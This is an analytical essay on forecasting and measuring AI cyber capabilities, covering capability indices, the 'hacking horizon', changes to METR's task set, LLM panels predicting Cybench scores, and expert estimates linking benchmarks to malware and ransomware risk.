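Epoch AI used its Cyber Epoch Capabilities Index (Cyber ECI) to judge Mythos Preview. The index combines scores from about fifteen benchmarks using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. Simply averaging the percentages would make a model that took only easy tests look better than one that took only hard ones.

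In a simple version,

log(s / (1 − s)) = c − d

where s is the score, c is the model's capability and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose three invented models have these scores:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 12% |
| B | 98% | 50% |
| C | Not tested | 73% |

For model A, the left side is 2 on the easy benchmark and −2 on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 4 units more difficult. On the hard benchmark, the left side is 0 for model B and 1 for model C. That puts B 2 units above A and C 3 units above A, even though C was never tested on the easy benchmark. C would have scored about 99% there, one percentage point more than B. The hard benchmark therefore provides nearly all the information about whether B or C is better. Models tested on both benchmarks, such as A, connect the two scales.

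Epoch AI says that much of Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the earlier trend came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench, where models still had room to improve. Mythos Preview was close to the maximum score on Cybench and CyberGym, so an index built only from those two would have shown a much smaller advance, or none.

In July, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend. Two big jumps by different companies are less likely to be a fluke than one, and Epoch AI described them as an apparent break in the trend. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would probably have been too low for both models.

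To use a benchmark in this way, Epoch AI must decide the highest score a model could get on it. Epoch AI chose 65% for ExploitGym, where some tasks are probably impossible, and any limit of 50% or more gave similar results.

The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts. SCONE-bench counts a success if any of eight attempts works, and OpenAI's own cyber ranges allow sixteen, while Cybench's results are for a single attempt. These differences are harmless if every model gets the same number of attempts on a given benchmark, since extra attempts just make that benchmark look easier. It is a bigger problem if one company spends more effort than another on the same test, because the extra effort will show up in the index as capability.

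An index is also harder to interpret than a time horizon. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, Epoch AI can combine many kinds of test because it doesn't tie its scale to anything outside the tests, such as human working time. A rise of five units means a model is doing better on these benchmarks, but it has no obvious meaning for a company wanting to know whether its network is safe. Because the method estimates everything together, adding a new benchmark can also change the index values of old models.

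### AI 2027's "hacking horizon"

The security supplement to AI 2027 needed a measure that would continue after Cybench reached 100%. Dean defined the hacking horizon as the time T for which an AI can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team time T. The conversion from Cybench has two steps:

- Real hacking tasks have vaguer goals than competition puzzles. Dean therefore assumed that solving nearly all puzzles up to a given first solve time (the fastest human team's time) corresponds to solving half of all hacking tasks at the matching length.
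- Organisers choose puzzles that teams can solve, while a team on a real job may have to try about five equally slow approaches. Dean therefore assumed that the average real task would have a first solve time five times as long, and divided the puzzle time by five.

The hardest Cybench puzzle took the fastest team about 25 hours, so a score of 100% corresponds to a hacking horizon of 5 hours. Dean projected horizons of 10 minutes for the end of 2024, 50 minutes for the end of 2025 and 5 hours for the end of 2026.

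Dean's reason for dividing by five doesn't justify the division. Suppose a team on a real job tries five approaches that take 5 hours each, and only the last one works. The job takes 25 hours, so by Dean's own definition it is a 25-hour task, not a 5-hour one. The vagueness of real tasks could justify a shorter horizon, but Dean already allowed for that in the first step.

Measured horizons allow a rough check of the projection. Dean later multiplies team time by five to get individual working time, which cancels the earlier division by five. The 50 minutes projected for December 2025 becomes about 4.2 hours of one expert's work. Lyptus measured 3.1 hours for models released around February 2026, or 10.5 hours with the larger budget, so the projection was about right. Without the division, it would have been 21 hours, twice the higher measurement.

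This is only weak support for the assumption about real tasks. Lyptus's tests included puzzle benchmarks, whose tasks are known to have solutions, so these benchmarks can't measure how much time attackers waste on real systems. The division may have worked because it offset a different mistake. Five people rarely finish a puzzle five times as fast as one person, so multiplying a team's time by five probably overstates the work involved. A proper test would time expert teams on a random sample of real jobs, including those they gave up on.

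Dean's figure for the end of 2026 is equivalent to 25 hours of one expert's work. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts. That suggests AI was close to the projected level seven months early, at least on one weakly defended network.

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a fivefold error would move a forecast by about 11 months. Such an error matters less in Dean's projections for 2027. Cybench can't be used to estimate the hacking horizon after models score 100%, so Dean extended the horizon using the scenario's assumed acceleration of AI research. The horizon grows from 5 hours in December 2026 to 200,000 hours a year later, doubling every 24 days. Almost all of that growth depends on the assumption about research.

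### Can a new measure settle an old forecast?

In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with the current 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how the estimates changed for models that had not changed at all:

| Measure | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
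| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

A forecast that GPT-5 would have a horizon of at least three hours would have been wrong with the old tasks but right with the new ones. Forecasts based on the trend would change too, because a doubling time of 165 days means that the horizon grows 4.6-fold in a year, while 131 days means almost 7-fold.

METR considers the new set of tasks better, and it has more than twice as many tasks of 8 hours or longer. But METR also says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. It would therefore be unfair to mark an old forecast wrong because of the new figure, unless the forecasters had agreed to accept whatever version METR was using at the end of the forecast period.

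Correcting a mistake, unlike changing the tasks or the definition, gives a better estimate of the same quantity. For example, METR (2026) reported in March 2026 that fixing an error in how it fitted its curves had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected number should replace the old one unless the forecast's rules make the first published figure final.

When the measure has changed, the simplest check is to test the same models with both versions. If both give the same answer, either can settle the forecast. GPT-5's horizon was above two hours with either set of tasks, so a forecast of "more than two hours" was right. The versions give different answers for "more than three hours", and that forecast should be judged on the original tasks. If nobody can run them any more, the fairest outcome is to cancel the question.

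Comparisons between models may change less than absolute scores do when the tasks change. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used only 70 of its 96 short tasks to compare new models with old results. On those tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. When the researchers ran all 96 tasks with 20 times as many tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models. Either version could therefore settle a forecast that open models would be about four months behind on these tasks, although the scores would differ.

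The Cyber ECI and time horizons can't settle a Cybench forecast, because neither produces a Cybench score. Someone who predicted 100% for the end of 2026 deserves credit for that number, but not for any expectation that models would go much further. To get credit for that, they needed to make a second forecast in 2025 about a harder test.

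## Can language models predict benchmark scores, and what does success prove?

Language models can estimate a missing benchmark score to within about five points on average when they can see the scores of similar agents. Human forecasts of Cybench scores for the end of 2025 were off by as much as 20 points, but those forecasters had a harder task because the agent that set the record didn't exist yet. A model filling a gap in a finished table can usually see scores on both sides of the gap.

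Lorenz and Fritz ran the most detailed test on cyber benchmarks, using two LLM panels, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Each panel had five members with different roles: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

On Cybench, each of the five panel members estimated one agent's hidden score from the other 19 scores and short descriptions of the agents, and the researchers averaged the five estimates. They did the same for 23 agents on CyberGym. BountyBench has three scores for each of ten agents, so they hid one of the 30 scores at a time, and the panel could still see the same agent's other two.

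Members of a full Delphi panel read an anonymous summary of each other's reasoning and then revise their estimates. The benchmark tests seem to have skipped this step. Lorenz and Fritz report 400 requests to each model for Cybench, one for each combination of five roles, 20 agents and four prompt versions, leaving none for a second round. The results therefore measure the average of five separate guesses rather than any benefit from discussion.

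### How close were the estimates?

Across the two models and three benchmarks, the estimates correlated with the actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with mean errors of 4.5 to 6.1 points. On Cybench the mean error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1, or about two tasks out of 40. Both panels put roughly 95% of the pairs of Cybench agents in the right order.

These correlations are higher than the 0.87 to 0.95 in the study's first version, from February 2026, but a wider spread of scores could explain the increase even if the panels became no more accurate. The first version had 16 Cybench agents, with scores from 5% to 55%. The current one adds Claude Opus 4.5 at 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 93%, which raises the standard deviation of the scores from about 14 points to 24. Predictions with random errors of 6 points would have a correlation of about 0.92 with the first set of scores and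 0.97 with the second.

Calibration error can't exceed the mean error on the same predictions, so on Cybench it was at most 4.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1. A perfectly calibrated panel could show about that much error by chance. These results therefore show no sign of miscalibration, but the test was too small to detect it unless it was large.

The panels were much worse at estimating the uncertainty in their predictions. The ranges they gave contained the actual score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. The ranges at the 39% end were far too narrow, and a risk calculation that used them would give a result that looked much more certain than it was.

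### Why the average of the other agents gets −1

Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with a simple baseline that predicts each agent's score as the average of the other agents' scores. This baseline's correlation with the actual scores is exactly −1, the worst possible, and would be for any set of scores. The February version presents the panels' high correlations as an achievement in spite of the baseline's result.

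Call the held-out score q, the sum of all the scores S, and the number of agents n. The average of the remaining agents is

m = (S − q) / (n − 1)

S and n are the same whichever agent is missing, so m depends only on q. Each one-point increase in q lowers m by 1 / (n − 1) points. The graph of m against q is therefore a straight line that slopes downwards, and the correlation between them is −1. If all the scores are equal, the correlation is undefined.

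The baseline predicts each agent's Cybench score by averaging the scores of the other 19 agents. All 20 scores add up to 562.5, so it predicts (562.5 − 93) / 19, or 24.7%, for Opus 4.6, the strongest agent, and (562.5 − 5) / 19, or 29.3%, for Llama 3 70B, the weakest. It ranks the agents in reverse because removing a higher score leaves a lower average. Even random guesses would usually correlate better with the actual scores, so beating the baseline on correlation is no evidence of skill.

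The baseline is more useful for judging the size of the errors. Its mean error on the Cybench table is 20.0 points, more than four times that of either panel. The panels clearly used information from the names, descriptions and other scores, but only a better baseline could show how much understanding this took.

### A simple rule that does almost as well

One such baseline uses only the developer and the order of release. It predicts that an agent will score halfway between the models its developer released just before and just after it. A developer's oldest and newest models have only one neighbour, so the baseline uses that neighbour's score. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mixtral 8x22B are each the only model from their developer in the table, so for them it uses the median score of the other 19 agents.

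On the published Cybench table, this rule has a mean error of 6.2 points and a correlation of 0.96. The correlation is well within the range that Lorenz and Fritz report for their panels across the three benchmarks. The panels' errors were one or two points smaller, but with only 20 agents the difference could be luck. But a rule that works is easy to find after seeing the scores, and nobody gave the panels this one.

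Anthropic and OpenAI released some models in pairs on the same day, so the order within each pair is arbitrary. Putting Claude Opus 4 before Claude Sonnet 4 instead of after it raises the rule's error to 6.5 points. Swapping OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini doesn't change the error because they have the same score.

Some scores on the other two benchmarks are also easy to predict. CyberGym's 23 agents include four that run GPT-4.1 with different scaffolds, and they score 7.2%, 7.4%, 9.0% and 9.4%. The average of any three is within about 1.5 points of the fourth. On BountyBench, no agent detects more than 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, so guessing that each agent's detection score equals the average of the other nine gives a mean error of only 3.2 points. Detection scores make up a third of the table, and a forecaster could predict them well knowing only that detection is hard.

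### Filling a gap or predicting a record

Of the 20 Cybench scores, 18 lie between the highest and lowest of the others, so the panels could estimate nearly all of them by interpolation. Companies and governments usually want to know how well the next model will do, which requires predicting a score above all the existing ones. In each benchmark's table, only the best agent tests this. On CyberGym that was Opus 4.6, which scored 66.6%, while the best agent shown to the panels scored 60.2%. Opus 4.6 produced the largest deviation of any CyberGym agent.

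The Claude models' scores on Cybench show how much knowing later results helps with forecasting. The table compares the midpoint rule with a forecast that each new model will score the same as the previous one.

| Model | Actual score | Midpoint of neighbours | Previous model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 26.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 29% | 20% |
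| Claude Opus 4 | 38% | 36.5% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38% | 49% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 76.5% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 82% | 82% |
| Mean error | | 5.5 points | 10.4 points |

The midpoint rule misses Opus 4.5's score by only 5.5 points because it uses the 93% scored by a model that Anthropic released three months later. Without that score, the closest available estimate would be Sonnet 4.5's 60%, which is 22 points off, close to the median forecaster's 20-point error in the AI Digest survey. A sensible forecaster would add something for expected progress, but deciding how much to add is the hard part of forecasting, and a later model's score largely reveals the answer.

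### Could the panels have known the answers already?

BountyBench and CyberGym came out in May and June 2025, after both models' training data ended. Cybench is older, so Lorenz and Fritz checked in two ways whether the models had memorised its scores.

In the first test, the researchers asked each model for every agent's Cybench score without showing it any other results or descriptions. The mean error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 for the panels. They take this as evidence that the panels did not rely on memory.

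This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it includes agents whose scores the models couldn't have memorised. For GPT-5.1, 11 of the 20 results were published after its training data ended. Even if it had reproduced the nine older scores perfectly and predicted 9% for each newer agent, its mean error would have been about 18.9 points. A fairer check would compare recall with the panel's estimates on the nine older agents alone.

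The second check avoids this problem by testing the panels only on agents whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. The mean error was 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 on 11 such agents and 6.7 for Opus 4.1 on eight. These errors are somewhat larger than the overall errors, but Lorenz and Fritz found the differences were within the range expected by chance.

The small rise probably has little to do with memory. GPT-5.1's overall error of 4.5 points implies an error of about 3.5 points on the nine older agents. Those agents' scores are easier to predict because they are close together, all between 5% and 17.5%. Predicting each one from the average of the other eight would give an error of only 2.8 points. For the 11 newer agents, the midpoint rule has an error of 6.6 points, slightly worse than GPT-5.1's panel.

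#### Hiding the names

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the predictions while withholding the agents' identities, the benchmark's identity or both. In the February version, showing the panel only the numbers reduced the correlation from above 0.85 to about zero or below on Cybench, and from above 0.94 to between 0.5 and 0.7 on CyberGym. On BountyBench it fell only from above 0.92 to about 0.82, since the panel could still use the agent's two other scores. On Cybench, knowing the agent's identity helped much more than knowing the benchmark's.

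The researchers argue that panels relying on memory would have shown the opposite pattern, with predictions for Cybench depending least on the agents' names. This doesn't follow, because a model can't recall the score of an agent it can't identify. Hiding the names would hurt a model that remembers scores just as it would hurt one that reasons about the agents, so the result shows that the panels used the names but not whether they used them to recall scores or to reason.

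The February version also quotes a panel member's reasoning with and without model names. Without names, it noticed that the scores formed a rough ladder and estimated the missing one at 32.5%. With names, it reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than the Claude 4 models but "clearly stronger than o3-mini", and estimated about 30%. Lorenz and Fritz call both estimates reasonable and the second argument substantive. But GPT-4o actually scored 12.5%, well below o3-mini's 22.5%, so the second estimate was 17.5 points too high. This is only one example, but it shows that a sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate.

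#### Hints in the descriptions

Some of the descriptions shown to the panels contain hints about the scores they were supposed to predict. The description of Gemini 1.5 Pro includes the statement that "lower success reflects weaker autonomous exploitation" than that of the top Anthropic and OpenAI models. The one for Llama 3 70B includes the phrase "limited autonomous exploitation capability", and the one for Claude Opus 4 includes a reference to a higher success rate than earlier Claude models had. Lorenz and Fritz generated the descriptions automatically from model cards and similar publications, which may be how the results got in.

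The hints contain no numbers, but they indicate roughly where an agent belongs. They also complicate the first memory check, because the models answered from memory without descriptions. Still, they can't explain most of the panels' success. The four newest Cybench agents have no description, and the correlations on CyberGym are also at least 0.91 even though its current descriptions contain no results. Rerunning the Cybench test with only the agents' names would measure the effect of the hints there.

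### What is the true score?

The held-out test assumes that each agent has one Cybench score. In a single run, Zhang and colleagues score each task 0 or 1, so a run over all 40 tasks can produce only multiples of 2.5%. But the table includes a score of 38%, which would require solving 15.2 tasks, as well as scores of 39%, 82% and 93%.

These scores must come from averaging several runs, from fewer than 40 tasks, or both. Even a score that one run of all 40 tasks could produce, such as Sonnet 4.5's 60%, can come from a different procedure. Anthropic left out tasks for that score as well as for the 82% and 93%. Lorenz and Fritz took the scores from Cybench's website, which defines the column only as the success rate without subtask guidance. That definition doesn't specify the number of attempts, the scaffold or the token budget.

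The true score can change by as much as the panels' typical error. The February version of the study listed Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, and the current version lists the same model at 60%. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 differ by 7 points between a set of 39 tasks and a set of 35.

Different testers also get different results. Princeton HAL tested eight of the models in the table, and its scores differ from the table's by 3.4 points on average. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 20% in Princeton's tests instead of 10%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% instead of 7.5%. Some of the gap comes from newer versions of the same models, and some is probably luck. But a panel that predicted the table perfectly would still miss Princeton's scores by 3.4 points on average, so an error of 4.5 points leaves little room for meaningful improvement.

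The mixture of procedures may also make the scores easier to predict. All the scores of 60% or more come from Anthropic, which had strong reasons and a large budget to get good results from its own models. A panel that correctly predicts a high score for a recent Claude model may be right partly because Anthropic ran the test, so a correct prediction doesn't separate the model's skill from the effort spent on testing it.

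### Predicting without a language model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, show that ordinary statistics can also predict missing scores. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks of all kinds, with 23% of the cells filled. Their method converts percentages to log-odds, puts the benchmarks on a common scale, and predicts each missing value as

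overall level + model's strength + benchmark's easiness + correction

The correction uses two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. It accounts for cases such as a model being better at coding than its general strength suggests.

The researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. In a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 new models using only data from before each model's release plus five of its own scores, with a median error of 4.8 points. Because a few large misses barely affect a median, these figures aren't directly comparable with the panels' mean errors. Still, a method that uses no information about what the benchmarks measure can achieve similar accuracy, even for new models, once it has a handful of their scores.

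Zeng and Papailiopoulos also had to combine scores from different testers and procedures, and they acknowledge that changing the scaffold can move a score by more than 5 points. They say their method predicts what the public record would show, rather than what a controlled test would find. The panels also predict what the public record would show.

### Harder tests for language models

Language models predict benchmark scores much less accurately when they have no other scores to compare. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 written descriptions of tests, with the benchmarks' names removed, and asked how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. On results from papers published in 2025, its mean error was 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average. In a small comparison, GPT-5 also did better than seven PhD students, who had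 an error of 19.6 points on the same questions. So GPT-5 could judge roughly how hard a test was, but its typical error was about three times that of the panels on Cybench.

#### New models and new benchmarks

Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, tested the part of predicting benchmark scores that depends on knowing the AI systems. They asked language models to estimate how well named systems would do on a benchmark, without showing them any of its results. The three language models they compared, including Claude Opus 5.5, ordered 77% to 80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 64% for ranking newer systems higher.

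Nearly all of this knowledge comes from the system's name. Opus 5.5 ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when it saw only the name and a few sample questions, and 82.0% with a full description. This fits the Cybench results, where the panels also relied on names. It also suggests that the models mostly know which systems are strong, rather than working out what a particular benchmark demands.

Shan and colleagues judge how useful an estimate is by comparing it with a short test. If a system gets k of n random questions right, a simple estimate of its success rate is (k + 1) / (n + 2). The language model's estimate was about as accurate as this method with four questions on one set of benchmarks and eight on another. The model's estimate is useful before anyone has run a test, but after about seven real answers the starting estimate made almost no difference to the predictions.

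The advantage over release dates shrinks for benchmarks and systems that appeared after the training data ended. On eight newer benchmarks, Opus 5.5's estimates explained 49% of the variation between systems, while release dates explained 35%. Opus 5.5 ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than release dates did, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4.1, an older model, did 21 points better than release dates for systems from before its training cutoff and 4 points worse for later ones.

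Newer systems seem harder to rank by any method that relies on names and dates, so lost memory isn't the whole explanation. For systems released after Opus 5.5's cutoff, published scores on other benchmarks gave the best ranking, ordering 83% of pairs correctly. A new model's other results are therefore the best starting point for predicting its hacking score.

#### Experiments that nobody has run

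Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested models on new experiments whose results they could not have remembered. They had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, asked five leading models to predict the effect of each change, and then ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 predicted the outcomes best, with an R² of 0.49 (a correlation of 0.7), and Kimi K3 did worst, with an R² of 0.13. Opus 5.5 got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time.

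The researchers also conclude that every model underestimates large changes. They fitted a line to the predicted changes against the actual ones, and its slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and lower for the other models. But even a good forecaster should have a slope below 1. Large changes are partly due to luck or details that nobody could foresee, so sensible predictions vary less than the actual changes do.

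A forecaster is too cautious if the reverse slope, the average actual change for each unit of predicted change, is above 1. This slope equals R² divided by the first slope, which gives 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four models. The actual changes were therefore smaller, on average, than the models predicted, and scaling the forecasts down would have made them more accurate.

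The same reasoning applies to record benchmark scores. If we pick the best agent after seeing the results, an honest forecast for it will usually turn out too low, because it came out on top partly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The large miss on Opus 4.6's CyberGym score is therefore weak evidence of a general bias in the panels.

#### Forecasts of progress

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about scientific advances made after their training data ended. The models were close to chance at judging whether a described advance would happen. They also predicted that advances would happen later than they did, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4, the newest of the six.

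The predicted dates were too late partly because the researchers included only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who correctly thought an advance might come in 2026 or 2029 would seem to predict dates that are too late, because the advances that took until 2029 are missing from the list. The answers on whether an advance would happen don't have this problem, so their near-chance accuracy is better evidence of weak forecasting.

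More recent systems forecast much better in general. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as those about politics and economics. But the best human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since done so. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, since 5% events do happen, but Alexander describes the same error every year. If that continues, a panel that is good at estimating missing scores in last year's table may still underestimate next year's scores.

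### What does passing the test prove?

Predicting a Cybench score has little practical value in itself, since anyone can run the benchmark and most runs on Princeton HAL's leaderboard cost less than $20. Lorenz and Fritz argue that a panel must be able to predict scores and respond to relevant evidence before its risk estimates can be trusted, but they don't treat passing these tests as proof that the estimates are trustworthy. As further support, they compare the panel with human experts.

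This defence is sound, but a pass should raise our confidence less the more easily an unreliable panel could also pass. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 30% chance that a panel can estimate risk reliably, and that a reliable panel always passes. If 20% of unreliable panels also pass, a pass raises the chance to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 68%. If 80% of them pass, the chance rises only to 35%.

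The midpoint rule suggests that the real figure is closer to the second case. It predicts Cybench scores about as well as the panels do, and it becomes useless when the names are hidden, so it responds to evidence in the required way. But it contains no information about hacking and can't estimate an attack's chance of success. A language model contains far more information than this rule, but these tests don't require it to use that information.

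The panels also fell short of part of the researchers' own standard. Under the February version, a reliable estimator's ranges must contain the true value about as often as stated, and failure on calibration is disqualifying. The panels' ranges contained the answer 39% of the time, which doesn't meet that condition on any ordinary reading. The point estimates may still be useful, but a risk estimate needs a well-calibrated range even more than a benchmark prediction does, because no later measurement will reveal that the range was too narrow.

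## Can benchmark scores anchor estimates of real-world cyber risk?

A score of 60% on Cybench gives a security expert little idea of what a criminal could do with the model. Researchers who want to estimate risk therefore describe the model by the hardest task it can reliably solve, as Murray and colleagues did in their study of malware. Estimating an attacker's chance of success with models that can solve harder and harder tasks gives a curve that links capability to risk, and anyone can later place a new model on it.

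Murray and colleagues used the same method again in a larger study of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The method assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can also solve every easier one, which real agents often can't. For the ransomware study, the researchers ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty. The best agent they knew of had found the flaws in tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. The researchers call the procedure imperfect, and because of it the experts' answers describe an agent whose successes track task difficulty more consistently than the real agent's did.

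### One step of an attack, two panels

In the malware study, experts considered a scenario in which a criminal group had already tricked its way into a large American company and needed working malware. The experts had to assume that the group had full use of the model, without safeguards. For each puzzle, they had 15 minutes to read a summary, make an estimate, discuss it within their panel and revise it.

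Nine experts attended. The researchers left out two who had misread the question, and two others had to leave halfway through. The estimates for the last three puzzles therefore come from five people, three in panel A and two in panel B. These are the averages of the revised estimates, compared with a baseline of 25% without AI:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | First solve time | Panel A | Panel B | All experts |
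|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Lorenz and Fritz put the average gap between the panels' estimates at 16.6 percentage points, but the gap grows from 1 point for the easiest puzzle to 34 for the hardest. Leading models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so the estimates for the hardest puzzle are the relevant ones for today's models. For that puzzle, one panel estimated that AI raises the group's chance of success from 25% to 38%, while the other estimated that it raises it to 72%.

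The panels' first estimates for Frog WAF were already more than 30 points apart, so their final discussion didn't create this gap, though earlier discussions may have contributed to it. Some experts felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time, so the ordering may explain part of the upward slope.

#### The trouble with Unbreakable

In Unbreakable, the player must make a Python program reveal a file, but the program bans many characters and words from the player's input. The fastest human team took about two hours, nearly three times as long as for Network Tools. Yet the five experts who judged both puzzles gave an average of 36% for Network Tools and 35% for Unbreakable. One thought Unbreakable was tedious rather than creative and noted that much has been written about such tricks. Another suspected that the solve time was misleading about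 Unbreakable's difficulty.

If they were right, Unbreakable distorts the curve, making a model that can solve two-hour puzzles appear no more dangerous than one that stops at 42 minutes. Leaving out this one puzzle and drawing a straight line between its neighbours, with time on a logarithmic scale, would raise the same model's estimated risk from 35% to about 43%.

An estimator who takes the solve time at face value may make the opposite mistake. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same questions to their LLM panels, which estimated 51% to 61% for Unbreakable, well above both human panels. The researchers suggest the inflated solve time may be why. Using several puzzles at each difficulty level would make the curve depend less on any one puzzle.

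### From a probability to a sum of money

Creating malware is only one step of an attack. Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the total annual harm from one type of ransomware attack, in which a group of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public website or device. Experts estimated how AI would change ten quantities:

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Benchmark used |
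|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | BountyBench |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | BountyBench |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | BountyBench |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | BountyBench |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | BountyBench |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% | Cybench |
| Chance of locking the data | 80% | Cybench |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | Cybench |
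| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | Cybench |
| Cost of recovery | $650,000 | Cybench |

The attack succeeds only if every technical step does. Each chance assumes that the attacker has completed the step before, so the researchers can multiply them. Together with four easier steps that they kept fixed, such as copying files out of the network, the product is 6.4%. The average cost of a successful attack is the recovery cost plus 30% of the ransom, or about $0.8 million. The baseline risk is then

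10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Nine experts each estimated the ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, with a range for every estimate. After a discussion, they each made all 50 estimates again. To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the total. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

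The calculation multiplies most of the quantities, so moderate errors in the same direction compound quickly. If all ten baseline values were 20% too high, the total would be about four and a half times too high.

Several quantities are also only weakly connected to the benchmarks. The researchers linked Cybench to the victim's decision to pay because some of its puzzles involve encryption, which might indicate how well the attackers can lock the data. They admit that neither benchmark is ideal for this, and that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either. Experts can still estimate these quantities for each level of AI capability, but their estimates mostly reflect their beliefs about extortion.

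#### Simulated experts

The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security experts. On average, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of numbers and costs were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans predicted a much larger total increase in harm from AI, in some cases more than ten times the model's estimate.

The humans were also an imperfect standard. One person gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently because they ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

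With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million a year, with a 5% to 95% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could do every task in both benchmarks, the most likely total was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Each range is far wider than the difference between the two totals. The study also covers eight other types of attack, for which all the estimates of AI's effect come from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets critics find exactly where they disagree.

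### How LLM panels compared with the humans

Lorenz and Fritz repeated both studies with panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from panel A's by 5.0 points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Lorenz and Fritz note that GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to panel A's than the two human panels' estimates were to each other.

This agreement is weak evidence that GPT-5.1's estimates are accurate, because nobody knows which human panel was right. The panels are 16.6 points apart on average, so GPT-5.1's estimates must be at least 11.6 points from panel B's. It is also easy to come close to one panel, since someone who ignored the puzzles and answered 25% every time would be only about 6 points from panel B on average.

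Five simulated experts running on one model also varied less than five people would, and were closer to one opinion than to five. In the ransomware study, changing the expert's role but not the model changed the first estimates by 2.4 points on average, while changing the model but not the role changed them by 4.8. After the panel members saw a summary of each other's views, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

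#### Counting attackers

The LLM panels were close to the humans on most of the probabilities in the ransomware study. The number of attackers and attempts was another matter. For the most capable AI, the median estimates in the second round were:

| | Baseline | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
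| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The last row multiplies the two medians. By that measure, Opus 4.1's estimate of the number of attacks is about 13 times the humans' estimate and 19 times GPT-5.1's. Counts have no upper limit, so estimates of them can differ more widely than estimates of probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

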